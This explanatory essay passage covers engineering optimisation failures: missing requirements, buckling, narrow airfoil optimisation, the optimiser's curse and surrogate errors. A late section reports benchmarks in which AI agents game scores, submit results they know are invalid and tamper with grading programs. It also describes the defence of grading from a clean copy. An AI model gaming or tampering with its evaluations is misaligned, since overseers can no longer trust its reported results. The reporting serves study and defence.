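New models have to meet part of the standard from January 2027 and all of it by 2028, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Models already on sale have until 2029. Gasgoo dates the spread of hidden handles to 2020, so some new cars may still have them nine years later.

On 10 October 2026 the Chinese authorities proposed going further. Potter reports in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles* that their draft would ban outside handles that need electricity to pop out and release the door, but allow recessed handles that work mechanically. The draft also covers hazards that regulators haven't thought of yet. According to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026), carmakers would have to submit extra technical details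 for any "innovative design", and the authorities would reject poorly tested models.

### Ford's missing experience

At Ford, some knowledge never reached the written requirements. In June 2026 Charles Poon, who is in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly thought a high-quality product would come from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements that we had", as quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Jacobs's *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers* has "adjusting" in place of "ingesting", which would mean that Ford changed its requirements rather than feeding the existing ones to the AI, but in both versions the requirements and the AI were not enough.

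Early headlines said that Ford had rehired 350 engineers because its AI had fallen short. Ford later said that it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" to work alongside newer staff, and that AI is "only as good as the people using it". Despite its title, *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) also reports that some were rehired, some newly hired and some promoted.

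Most of the AI systems in these reports check products rather than design them. Ford installed 900 AI cameras to spot quality problems and has added more than 100,000 AI-driven software tests that engineers can quickly repeat after a late change. Jacobs also mentions automated systems that sped up decisions in design and manufacturing, but gives no example of a part that AI designed. The case is therefore weak evidence about generative design, but better evidence about the second premise, because a large carmaker with decades of paperwork found that its written requirements were incomplete.

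According to Jacobs, much of what experienced engineers knew was undocumented and left the company with them, so it never got into the AI's training data. An engineer may look at a bracket and feel that it will rattle after three winters without being able to state a rule. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge *tacit* and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Other knowledge would be easy to write down, but nobody has because everyone in the department knows it. An interview can recover knowledge of this sort, but tacit knowledge may only come out when the engineer sees a particular design, which is a good reason to have experienced people look at what a computer proposes.

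Ford's results since then have been mixed. Stan reports that Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's initial quality ranking for the first time in 16 years. But Ford also set a record for recalls in 2025, and Rosenholtz notes that this year's recalls may affect more vehicles even if there are fewer recalls. Ford also reorganised its engineering, manufacturing and quality teams in 2023 and created a 40-person software quality team, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the 350 specialists.

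### Engineers inspect and iterate

One objection is that engineers check an optimiser's result before building it, add any missing requirements they notice and run the search again. For example, anyone who has handled steel would see that a 7 mm steel rod a metre long can't hold up a car.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that iteration can work in their model if the search is efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an attribute without gaining something in return. The designers score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of an attribute divided by the resources needed to provide it. Small improvements in the score are then also real improvements, but the designers have to review the result and update the score before the search moves too far. Without the efficiency assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the search off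 at once.

Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute and its worth, and that they use an incomplete score precisely because they can't. He suggests a less demanding version that only requires people to tell better from worse. They stop the search when things seem to be getting worse overall, and then try a better score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works on this general approach of limiting the power of the optimisation.

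Even telling a better design from a worse one can be hard. Unlike the strut, which looks wrong, a flush door handle looks fine and works perfectly in the showroom. Its fault appears only when the power fails, and carmakers sold these handles for years before regulators intervened and recalls began. Carmakers eventually revised the design, but by then millions of people owned the cars.

Speed also makes inspection harder. JLR's engineers run 1,500 evaluations in a day, too many for anyone to examine each one. Engineers can examine the few best designs, but in those the search has gone furthest in trading other qualities for the stated objective. Commercial pressure may also shorten the review. China's industry ministry gave this as a reason for its October proposal, saying some carmakers had rushed out new models without enough validation, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car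 design, testing rules* (2026).

### Limits exclude the absurd designs

Another reply is that real searches have limits on every variable. If a car must have four seats and a mass of at least 1,200 kg, the computer can't produce a one-person tube. This is Neth's rescue by the lower bound, and it prevents many disasters. Car-design studies like Vatani and colleagues' start from a complete car and change only its outer shape, so the search can't remove the seats.

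However, the limits apply to individual variables, and the danger often comes from a combination of values. An engineer might sensibly allow the strut's diameter to vary from 5 to 30 mm. The faulty answer of 7.1 mm is well inside that range, and a metre is an ordinary length for a strut. A minimum of 18 mm would have prevented the failure, but only someone already thinking about buckling would choose it. Similarly, a minimum mass for the whole car doesn't protect the door beams, because the search can remove them and use their weight for panels that smooth the airflow underneath.

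Two online replies to Russell question whether extreme values are as likely as he suggests. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that they are likely only if the environment is perfectly known. That may be true of a machine acting in the world, but it is less reassuring for design by simulation, because an optimiser connected to a simulator has nothing outside the simulator to be uncertain about unless engineers add the uncertainty themselves.

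*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is less obvious when a variable only needs to reach some plausible value. Some engineering searches work this way. Vatani and colleagues, for example, asked for 10% less drag rather than the least possible, and the resulting designs still looked like cars. A modest target leaves fewer trade-offs worth making, but it doesn't determine which ones the search makes.

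### Learning the unwritten rules from examples

One possible way to capture unstated requirements is to train a generative model on existing designs. The model learns regularities that its makers never listed, some of which exist for good reasons. For example, nobody writes "the car must have a windscreen" in a specification, but a model trained on real cars will normally leave room for one.

A model trained on existing designs can learn only what the data contain. Many aerodynamic datasets describe the outside of a car and the air around it, so a model trained on them learns nothing about crash strength, repair costs or whether the doors open without power. A model can also learn poor design choices along with good ones. ETV Bharat, citing China Daily, says that about 60% of China's 100 best-selling electric and other new-energy cars had flush door handles. A model trained on those cars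 would routinely produce designs with flush handles.

Language models can draw on much more than shapes. Introductory textbooks on structures cover buckling, so a language model that reviewed the strut would have a good chance of pointing out the problem. This could make it a useful check on a specification, especially for a small firm without a structures expert. It would probably do worse on a problem like Ford's, where the knowledge was never written down. Door handles fall in between, because plenty of text now describes people trapped behind them, but much of it was written after the accidents.

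The compressor agent that Du and colleagues built in 2026 prompted the user for a missing efficiency target, yet it accepted a blade whose calculated stress exceeded a limit the user had stated. The missing target was easy to detect because efficiency was an expected input. A better test would be to take the specifications of finished products, delete requirements that engineers added after a failure, and count how many the language model requests without a hint.

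## Adding constraints, margins and more operating conditions

The metre-long steel strut folded at 264 N because the problem statement left out buckling. If the engineer adds that constraint and asks again for the lightest solid bar that can carry 10 kN, the answer is 17.7 mm thick. It has a cross-section of 246 mm² and a mass of 1.93 kg, about six times as much steel as before.

A tube does much better, because steel resists bending more effectively the further it lies from the centre line. For a thin tube with radius r and wall thickness t:

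A = 2πrt and I = A·r²/2

A tube with a radius of 15.5 mm and a wall 0.41 mm thick has a cross-sectional area of 40 mm² and a buckling load of 10 kN. It meets both constraints with 314 grams of steel, the same amount as in the bar that failed.

But it has nothing in reserve. The steel yields at 10 kN, the tube buckles at 10 kN, and both figures assume a perfectly straight tube. Suppose the middle of the tube is 0.8 mm out of line, about the thickness of a credit card. The load then bends the tube from the start, which moves the middle further out, which makes the load bend it more. The Perry-Robertson formula gives the load P at which the steel begins to yield:

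(P_Y − P)·(P_E − P) = η·P_E·P, with η = 2e/r for a thin tube

P_Y is the yield load of a straight tube, P_E is its buckling load and e is the initial bow. With both loads at 10 kN, a bow of 0.8 mm gives P = 7.3 kN, a loss of 27%. The table compares the tube with the solid bar, which has a slightly different formula for η.

| Initial bow | Load the tube can carry | Load the solid bar can carry |
|---|---|---|
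| None | 10.0 kN | 10.0 kN |
| 0.1 mm | 8.9 kN | 9.9 kN |
| 0.4 mm | 8.0 kN | 9.7 kN |
| 0.8 mm | 7.3 kN | 9.4 kN |

The solid bar loses little because its steel wouldn't yield until 61.5 kN, so there is room for some extra bending stress.

An engineer who noticed this could widen the tube without adding steel. At a radius of 25 mm, the buckling load rises to 26 kN, and the same bow reduces the load the tube can carry by only 9%. But the wall is now 0.25 mm thick, roughly as thin as a food tin's, and the problem does not yet include constraints for dents, rust or welding. At a radius of about 57 mm, even a perfect wall would wrinkle before the steel yielded. Each added constraint removes one weakness but moves the best design close to another.

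### When two failures arrive together

Engineers have known for decades that this happens to optimised structures in general. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out in his 1945 thesis how small flaws lower the load at which a structure collapses. For one common type of buckling, the law is

P_max = P_perfect·(1 − S·e^(2/3))

where e is the size of the flaw and S measures how sensitive the structure is. Because of the exponent, a flaw one eighth the size still costs a quarter as much strength, so better workmanship helps less than one would hope.

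In 1962 Koiter and Skaloud warned that S could be especially large when two kinds of buckling occur at the same load. Bushnell (1981) recounts in *Buckling of Shells* that van der Neut confirmed this for a column made of two flat plates joined by webs. Under enough load the plates ripple, which leaves them only about 41% as stiff against further compression. A short column is still stiff enough to stay up. But if the designer has made the plates ripple at the same load at which the whole column buckles, the sudden loss of stiffness makes the column collapse. Plates that are slightly wavy to begin with lose stiffness earlier, so the column collapses below its calculated load.

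An optimiser tends to produce such matches, because it can remove material wherever a design has strength to spare against one type of failure. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, cite two books by the British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt for the general warning, then work through a case very close to the strut. They sized a column so that yielding and buckling would occur at the same load, and found that more slender columns lost strength more sharply once they began to lean. When they made low sensitivity to crookedness a second objective, the search always chose the weakest steel allowed, because weaker steel requires a thicker column, which is less affected by being crooked.

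Physical tests support this. For *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels* (2001), Butler, Lillico and colleagues crushed five aluminium panels that an optimisation program had designed using standard buckling theory. In every panel, different kinds of buckling combined in the final collapse, and one combination was "violently unstable and unpredictable".

Matched designs aren't necessarily bad, however. Bushnell also describes a study of lattice columns and sandwich panels by Crawford and Hedgepeth, who found no great penalty for matching the buckling loads. A matched design may be close to the lightest one that works, but the designer still has to allow a margin for flaws rather than rely on the strength calculated for a perfect specimen.

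Adding a buckling constraint doesn't fix this, because it controls when the structure buckles and not what happens next. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, constrain the next stage as well. They approximate the load that a perfect structure can carry after it has buckled by an amount ξ as

P(ξ) = P₁·(1 + αξ + βξ²)

If α is zero and β is positive, the structure can carry a growing load after it buckles. If β is negative, its capacity falls as soon as it buckles. The optimiser must therefore keep α close to zero and β above a set minimum. Ferrari and Sigmund report that the resulting trusses and frames are less sensitive to flaws.

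Thin cylinders are harder to deal with. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) describes how a tiny change in the shape of a dent can make a cylinder buckle in a different way and abruptly change the load it can carry. A factory that limits only the depth of dents may therefore produce cylinders that differ greatly in strength.

### Designing for more than one condition

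A design can also fail because the search tested it in only one situation. In 1987, Mark Drela, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, designed a wing section by conventional methods for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes what happened when he used an optimiser to try to improve it.

With no limits on the shape, the computer soon produced a wing too thin to build. Through trial and error, Drela added constraints on thickness, edge angles and the wing's tendency to pitch. The computer then minimised drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. The lift coefficient is a dimensionless measure of lift that is higher when the aircraft flies more slowly. Drela reports a 13% reduction in drag, but it works out to 16% from his printed drag values.

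The gain came from a small bump that the optimiser had added to the wing's surface. Air flowing over this kind of wing separates from the surface, leaves a bubble of stagnant air and then reattaches, which adds drag. The bump was just high enough to fill the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes, leaving the bump in the wrong place. At lower lift the bump makes the bubble bigger, and at higher lift it makes the wing stall sooner. With more design variables, the optimiser shaped the bump more precisely, but the range of lift coefficients over which it helped shrank to almost nothing.

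Drela then added more conditions:

| Conditions in the objective | Bumps on the wing | Compared with the 1987 section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Less drag at that condition, worse in practice |
| 2 | 2 | Less drag at both, more in between, still worse in practice |
| 6 | 6 | Slightly better over part of the range, but hard to build |

Drela saw the same pattern on a wing section for much faster aircraft. Optimising at 0.74 times the speed of sound cut drag by 37% at that speed but increased it considerably at lower speeds. Optimising at four conditions gave an attractive improvement over most of the range, with four much fainter bumps. The constraints needed revising here too, because Drela had first fixed the section's thickness at one point, and the computer thinned it elsewhere, where a jet needs room for its main structural box.

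From these cases he inferred that the number of conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of design variables. This rule of thumb comes from two wing sections. If it also held for cars, a free-form body with 96 variables might need about 100 combinations of speed, wind angle and ride height. At two four-hour simulations per combination, one step of a gradient search would take one computer 33 days. Engineers can instead use fewer variables or forbid sharp curves, but this may exclude the best design. They can also constrain drag at a second speed, which *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* reports was enough to prevent the drag increase at lower speeds.

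*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2025) combines several operating conditions with an allowance for errors in the surrogate. The team ran 150,000 simulations of glider wings, trained five neural networks on just under half of them and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They then screened 16,384 wings, each described by six dimensions such as span and sweep, at 38, 45 and 52 m/s.

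Each prediction came with an interval, which the team had widened until it held all 14 quantities of interest at once in about 95% of test cases. A wing passed only if it met the constraints even at the unfavourable end of each interval. For example, the whole interval for lift had to be within 5% of the glider's weight. The team also rejected wings unlike those in the training data. Of the 2,998 wings that passed, 198 were on the Pareto front, and the team chose 20 of them for new simulations. Three of the 20 show the range:

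| Wing | Span | Average drag | Highest bending load at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least drag | 19.9 m | 27 N | 13.4 kN·m |
| Compromise | 15.2 m | 45 N | 9.7 kN·m |
| Least bending | 10.3 m | 100 N | 7.0 kN·m |

All 20 wings met every constraint at all three speeds, and the intervals contained all 14 quantities in 58 of the 60 simulations. Without the widening, they would have contained all 14 in only 10 simulations.

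This is a good result for the method, but it is limited evidence that the wings would perform well. The new simulations used the same program as the training data, and that program ignores air friction. They also used the same three speeds, so they can't reveal a loss of performance at 41 or 48 m/s. Drela's bumps can't appear here because every wing has the same fixed cross-section, which is a result of the choice of variables, not of the robust search. The glider also weighs the same whatever its span, so the 20-metre wing gets its low drag without the added weight of a longer structure. The model leaves out buckling, fatigue and flutter.

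### Margins and probabilities

The oldest protection against uncertainty is the *safety factor*, the load at which a part fails divided by the largest load that engineers expect. A constraint might require

failure load ÷ expected load ≥ 1.5

*Robust optimisation* puts the uncertainty into the search. Write u for everything the engineers can't control, such as the load and the crookedness of the tube. One version penalises designs whose results vary a lot, and another considers only the worst case in a chosen set U:

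minimise μ(x) + k·σ(x)

or minimise the largest value of f(x, u) for any u in U

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score as u varies, and the engineers choose a larger k the more they want to avoid variation. They treat constraints the same way.

*Reliability-based design* limits the chance of failure directly:

probability that g(x, u) > 0 must be at most p

where g is a constraint that the design violates when g is positive.

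The tube can show how these rules compare. If its radius stays at 15.5 mm and only the wall gets thicker, its yield load and buckling load both rise in proportion to the steel. Suppose the load averages 10 kN with a standard deviation of 1 kN, and finished tubes average 80% of their perfect strength with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If both follow a bell curve, the chance of failure is Φ(−β), with

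β = (average strength − average load) ÷ √(σ_strength² + σ_load²)

| Rule | Steel area | Mass | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tube, average load | 40 mm² | 314 g | 97% |
| Safety factor of 1.5 on the perfect tube | 60 mm² | 471 g | 1 in 23 |
| Worst case of 12 kN and a 0.8 mm bow | 66 mm² | 519 g | 1 in 270 |
| Average strength exceeds average load by 3 standard deviations | 68 mm² | 535 g | 1 in 740 |
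| Chance of failure at most 1 in 10,000 | 73 mm² | 573 g | 1 in 10,000 |

The order depends on the settings and doesn't show which method is best. A safety factor of 2 would give the safest tube, with about a 1 in 700,000 chance of failure.

The probability in the last row depends heavily on estimates that are hard to make, although it looks more scientific than a round number like 1.5. If the standard deviation of the load is really 2 kN, the same tube fails about once in 65 times. Rare failures depend on rare loads, and a company may have measured few of those. Worst-case methods have a similar problem, because somebody has to decide how bad the worst case can be. Christianson and Gramacy's method scores a design by the worst result within a certain distance of it, and they acknowledge that users are reluctant to commit to that distance in advance.

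### Finding the requirements

All these methods start from a list of requirements and uncertainties, and engineers have several ways to make the list longer.

Engineers begin with standards, which are largely written in response to past failures. China's rules for car door handles now include a test without power because people could not get out of burning cars. Standards can also replace difficult calculations. *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) takes its limits on the proportions of stiffening ribs from a British standard for pressure vessels, so it does not have to simulate one of the ways the ribs can collapse. But people write standards with ordinary designs in mind, and an optimiser may propose a design they did not anticipate.

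*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a more systematic search. A team asks how each part of the product could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. For a flush door handle, one entry would cover the loss of power in a crash. The team traditionally scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. A trapped passenger might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and a squeaky handle 3 × 7 × 4 = 84, so a team that ranked failures by combined score alone would fix the squeak first. It makes more sense to consider severity first.

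Records of past failures include events that a design team might not imagine. Bushnell begins his survey with several failures. A 38-metre steel water tower in Belgium collapsed in 1972 while being filled for the first time. In 1980 an earthquake in California buckled more than 100 full wine tanks, because the sideways push of the wine squeezed the thin steel at the base. A rocket's payload cover failed a strength test because its designers had cut away the stiffening corrugations near a joint. The cover had plenty of strength elsewhere, so a calculation for the whole structure could miss the problem.

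Reviewers from other disciplines catch requirements that a specialist can miss. Drela's six-condition wing had a hollow in its upper surface and a strongly curved trailing edge, which the light structure of a human-powered aircraft could hardly accommodate. Someone who builds such wings would see the problem immediately. Drela concludes that the right objective and constraints are "not knowable at the outset" without long experience of similar problems, and that engineers using an optimiser still work by trial and error, but now revise the problem statement rather than the shape.

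A review has to be repeated when the design changes. The 2012 study of shells considered only the two dent patterns that were most dangerous for the initial design, but a different pattern may become the most dangerous as the optimiser alters the structure. The study recommends considering a wider range of patterns that changes with the design.

These methods all account only for what someone has specified. The tube with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure has a wall 0.75 mm thick. If rust removes 0.2 mm of it, the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 4, but the reliability calculation would not show this because it did not include rust among the uncertainties. A safety factor offers some protection against such surprises, as long as they act like extra load or missing steel. It would not have helped with the door handles, because even a motor twice as strong as necessary can't open a door without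 power.

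## Designs that score well because the model is wrong

The written requirements for the flush door handles had a gap. A search can also fail when the requirements are complete and the objective is right, because the computer relies on predictions that can be wrong. Adding constraints doesn't correct a wrong prediction. For example, the engineers want low drag and the computer predicts a drag coefficient of 0.264, but the finished car has 0.280.

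Engineers can tell the two failures apart by measuring the quantity that the search minimised, such as a car's drag. If the drag is as low as predicted but the car is still unsatisfactory, the search was missing a requirement. If the drag is higher than predicted, the model was wrong.

### The best of 1,000 predictions

Suppose a search compares 1,000 car shapes that all have a true Cd of 0.280. The surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005, or 5 drag counts, and the errors for different shapes are independent. For each shape,

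predicted Cd = true Cd + error

The true Cd is always the same, so the shape with the lowest prediction is simply the one with the most negative error. About one value in 1,000 from a bell curve lies more than 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest of 1,000 values is usually somewhere near there. On average it is 3.24 standard deviations below:

expected best prediction = 0.280 − 3.24 × 0.005 = 0.264

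The surrogate's errors average out to zero over all 1,000 shapes, so the apparent gain of 16 counts comes entirely from picking the shape with the lowest predicted value. This false gain grows with the number of shapes.

| Shapes compared | Expected false gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 counts |
| 10 | 8 counts |
| 100 | 13 counts |
| 1,000 | 16 counts |
| 10,000 | 19 counts |
| 1,000,000 | 24 counts |

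Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. That option tends to be worth less than estimated, even if the analysts estimated every option honestly.

Real designs do differ, which makes the curse milder. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 note, which corrected some of their simulation results, that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values spread out. The next table shows this for 1,000 cars whose true drag also follows a bell curve. The surrogate's errors still have a standard deviation of 5 counts.

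| Standard deviation of true drag | Predicted gain of the winner over the average car | True gain | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 counts | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 counts | 23 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 15 counts | 51 | 46 | 5 |

In the last row, the search has found an excellent car, and its predicted advantage is only slightly too large. The curse may hardly matter early in a project, when the shapes vary a lot, but it can account for most of the apparent progress later, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal.

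Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the car example, the correction moves each prediction towards the average:

corrected gain = predicted gain × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true drag values, and σ is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors. If both are 5 counts, a predicted gain of 23 counts shrinks to 11.5 counts.

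When σ is the same for every car, this correction reduces the expected gain but does not change the ranking. The ranking can change when some predictions are less certain than others. Suppose the average Cd is 0.280 and τ is 5 counts. Car A has a predicted Cd of 0.270 with a σ of 2 counts, and car B has a predicted Cd of 0.268 with a σ of 10 counts. The corrected values are 0.271 for A and 0.278 for B, so A is the better choice even though B has the lower predicted Cd.

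The calculation for 1,000 cars also assumes that the errors are independent. Similar shapes tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 slight variations of one roof give the search far fewer chances to find a large error than 1,000 unrelated cars would.

### Shapes unlike the training data

Car B's large error is typical of shapes that differ greatly from the training data. An optimiser that follows the lowest predictions can easily end up among such shapes, where the errors may be much larger than any engineers saw when they tested the surrogate.

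Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, express the problem in a formula. They study inverse design, in which the computer looks for a design that produces a chosen result. For a single number such as Cd, their formula becomes:

(true − target)² = (predicted − target)² + 2·(predicted − target)·Δ + Δ²

where Δ is the true value minus the predicted one. The search can only reduce the difference between the prediction and the target. If it makes that difference zero, the first two terms on the right vanish and Δ² remains. The design then misses the target by exactly the surrogate's error, and that error may be large if the design is unlike the training data.

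Their first experiment involved fluid seeping through a porous material. The computer had to find a permeability pattern that would produce a given pressure at every point. The team trained a surrogate on 6,000 examples, then tried several methods on 100 new problems. The table shows results for materials whose permeability varies continuously.

| Method | Relative error in pressure | Largest error |
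|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random start | 0.876 | 757 |
| Gradient search from a generative model's proposal | 0.134 | 9.4 |
| Gradient search restricted to patterns from a generative model | 0.023 | 0.24 |

All three methods followed the slopes of a learned surrogate, so the restriction on the patterns accounts for most of the difference in their results. The difference was much smaller for materials with only two levels of permeability, where the random start gave an error of 0.052 and the restricted search 0.011. Yang and colleagues report one error per method and don't compare it with the surrogate's prediction for the same designs. Their table therefore shows how badly the unrestricted search failed, but not the performance the surrogate had predicted for its designs.

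The same problem occurs in electronics. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, design the tiny metal coils that radio chips need at very high frequencies. They call a coil an "optimization illusion" if it meets its target almost perfectly in the surrogate but misses it by a wide margin in a full electromagnetic simulation. Their example plots a coil's quality factor, a measure of how little energy it loses, against frequency. The predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is shifted far enough from the predicted one that the coil misses its target. The paper doesn't quantify the gap.

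Song and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the surrogate is accurate on designs that engineers kept out of its training. Those test designs usually come from the same mixture as the training data, in which outstanding designs are rare, while the optimiser searches for outstanding ones. The surrogate's average error on ordinary coils is therefore a poor guide to its error on the best coil yet proposed.

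### Measurements on cars

*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (Fan, Bin and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on cars, first with a new car model and then with shapes that a search had produced. The team trained a surrogate on simulations of a people carrier, an SUV and a sedan, each in many slightly different shapes. Its average error on new variants of these vehicles was 1.16%. The team then tested it on 15 variants of a different sedan.

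| Measure on the unfamiliar sedan | Before new simulations | After new simulations |
|---|---|---|
| R² | −18.42 | 0.9525 |
| Average error | 14.88% | 1.84% |
| Pairs of cars in the right order | 60% | 92% |

An R² of −18.42 means that the surrogate's squared errors were more than 19 times as large as if it had predicted the average Cd for every car. It wasn't much use for ranking either, since guessing would put about 50% of the pairs in the right order. To fix the surrogate, the team simulated 150 variants of the new sedan and trained it further on 120 of them. The difference is too large to be luck, even with only 15 test cars.

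The surrogate made these errors before any search began because it had no data on that car. The team also ran searches and simulated the resulting designs. The table shows the drag reductions in counts.

| Vehicle | Predicted reduction | Simulated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| People carrier | 31 | 34 |
| SUV, first search | 26 | 16 |
| SUV, after more training | 25 | 29 |
| Familiar sedan | 13 | 13 |
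| Unfamiliar sedan, after more training | 15 | 20 |

In the first SUV search, the surrogate predicted a Cd of 0.3389 and the simulation gave 0.3486, so about 10 of the 26 counts of predicted improvement were false. The other results were as good as predicted or better. The optimiser's curse holds on average, so a single winning design can still do better than predicted. The team had also limited how far the search could move each part of the body, which probably kept most of the designs near the training data.

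Designs can score nearly as well in the full simulator as they do on the surrogate. Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, trained networks to design the laser pulses that compress a pellet of fusion fuel. One network's pulses missed the requested results by 1.93% according to the surrogate and by 2.07% in the full simulator. For another network, the errors were 1.65% and 2.01%.

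The conditions were favourable, though, because the project had a million simulated examples and its targets were results that other simulated pulses had already achieved. A network that only has to match known results is unlikely to propose unfamiliar pulses. Targeting a record energy yield would be a harder test.

### Errors in the simulator

An optimiser connected directly to a simulator avoids the surrogate's errors, but the simulator is also an approximation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes several evolutionary searches that found flaws in simulators.

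In one early experiment, a program bred virtual creatures to swim fast. The simulator used Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each one. The method worked well for ordinary movements, but its error grows quickly as movements get faster. For example, a weight bouncing on a spring without friction should keep bouncing to the same height. With 628 steps per bounce, Euler's method makes each bounce 3% bigger than the last. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, there are 63 steps per bounce and each bounce is 37% bigger than the last. The search produced creatures that twitched small body parts rapidly, and the accumulating errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

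In another experiment, the creatures were made of soft cells and moved over the ground. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The search produced creatures with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact, and the correcting force then threw them upwards. This made the creatures vibrate, which moved them quickly across the ground.

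Nobody was going to build these creatures, but a similar flaw in the simulator causes the chessboard patterns in topology optimisation, which is used to design real parts. Engineers can usually correct such a flaw once they have seen it. A chessboard is obvious in a picture of a bracket, but an error that lowers a car's predicted drag by 5 counts leaves no visible sign.

### Agents that game the score

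A language-model agent can have more ways to get a false score than an ordinary optimiser, which changes only the design variables. An agent that runs the software itself may also be able to change the mesh, the solver settings or the script that calculates the result. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction*, warn that a different way of adding up the surface pressures can shift the calculated drag enough to hide a real improvement. The same change could also make the calculated drag fall when the car's design has not changed.

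Two recent benchmarks measured how often AI agents game a score, in computing tasks rather than the design of physical products. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that agents had gamed the score in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. *OWE-Bench* (2026) found attempts to game the score in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Only eight of those attempts earned any reward, and tampering with the grading program never raised a score, because the final check used its own clean copy of the files.

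The rates aren't directly comparable, because *BAITBENCH* gave every agent a shortcut to see whether the agent would take it, while *OWE-Bench* looked for attempts in ordinary long tasks. The separate copy is the most useful detail for a carmaker. If an agent proposes a shape, a program that the agent can't change should mesh it, simulate it and calculate the drag.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct way to catch a surrogate's errors is to run the full simulation on the winning designs. For the 1,000 equal cars, this would give a Cd of about 0.280 for each finalist, showing that the search had found no improvement. Simulating twenty finalists at four hours each would take 80 hours on one computer.

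But checking the top-scoring designs can't recover good ones that the surrogate scored badly. A car with 10 counts less drag than the rest looks average if the surrogate overestimates its drag by 10 counts, so nobody will simulate it. Ren and colleagues add that engineers can't get back the time they spent developing a design before the simulation showed that its score was wrong.

Engineers can also forbid the search to go far from the training data. Fan and colleagues' surrogate turns each car into a list of numbers, h, and they measure how unusual that list is with the Mahalanobis distance:

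d = √((h − m)ᵀ·S⁻¹·(h − m))

where m is the average list for the training cars and S describes how the numbers vary together. A difference counts for less in a direction in which the training cars already vary a lot. If the winning car is more unusual than 60% of the training cars, the program sends it to the full simulator. This is a cautious setting, because about 40% of the training cars would fail the same test.

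Strictly limiting the search to designs that the surrogate model predicts reliably may exclude the best new shape. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimised small gliders. Without a limit, their optimiser moved to wing shapes for which the surrogate was unreliable. Requiring reliable predictions in every possible flight condition would have ruled out good wings because of conditions the glider never meets. They therefore require reliability only near the conditions along the glider's planned flight, and update those conditions as the wing changes.

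Staying close to the data doesn't fully prevent this either. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier system that generated chip layouts with the characteristics of real ones, but the layouts still made a surrogate model of the manufacturing process fail.

A penalty is softer than a limit. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, train a second network to distinguish new designs from the training data and add its verdict to the score. For drag, the score would be:

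score = predicted Cd + λ × (difference from the training data)

If λ is too small, the predictions are unreliable, and if it is too large, the search can't explore. The program adjusts λ as the search proceeds. It had the best average rank of the methods compared across a range of tasks, but that rank was 3.8, so other methods often did better on individual tasks.

The penalty can also use the surrogate's uncertainty, as in predicted Cd + k·σ. Bayesian optimisation rewards uncertainty instead, which makes sense when the next step is a simulation, but uncertainty should count against a design if the next step is to accept it.

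All of this needs a believable σ. Affinita and colleagues list several ways to estimate it, including from the disagreement among several networks and from the density of nearby training data. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, and they may all make the same mistake if they were trained on the same simulations, so their agreement is weak evidence for a shape unlike those in their training data.

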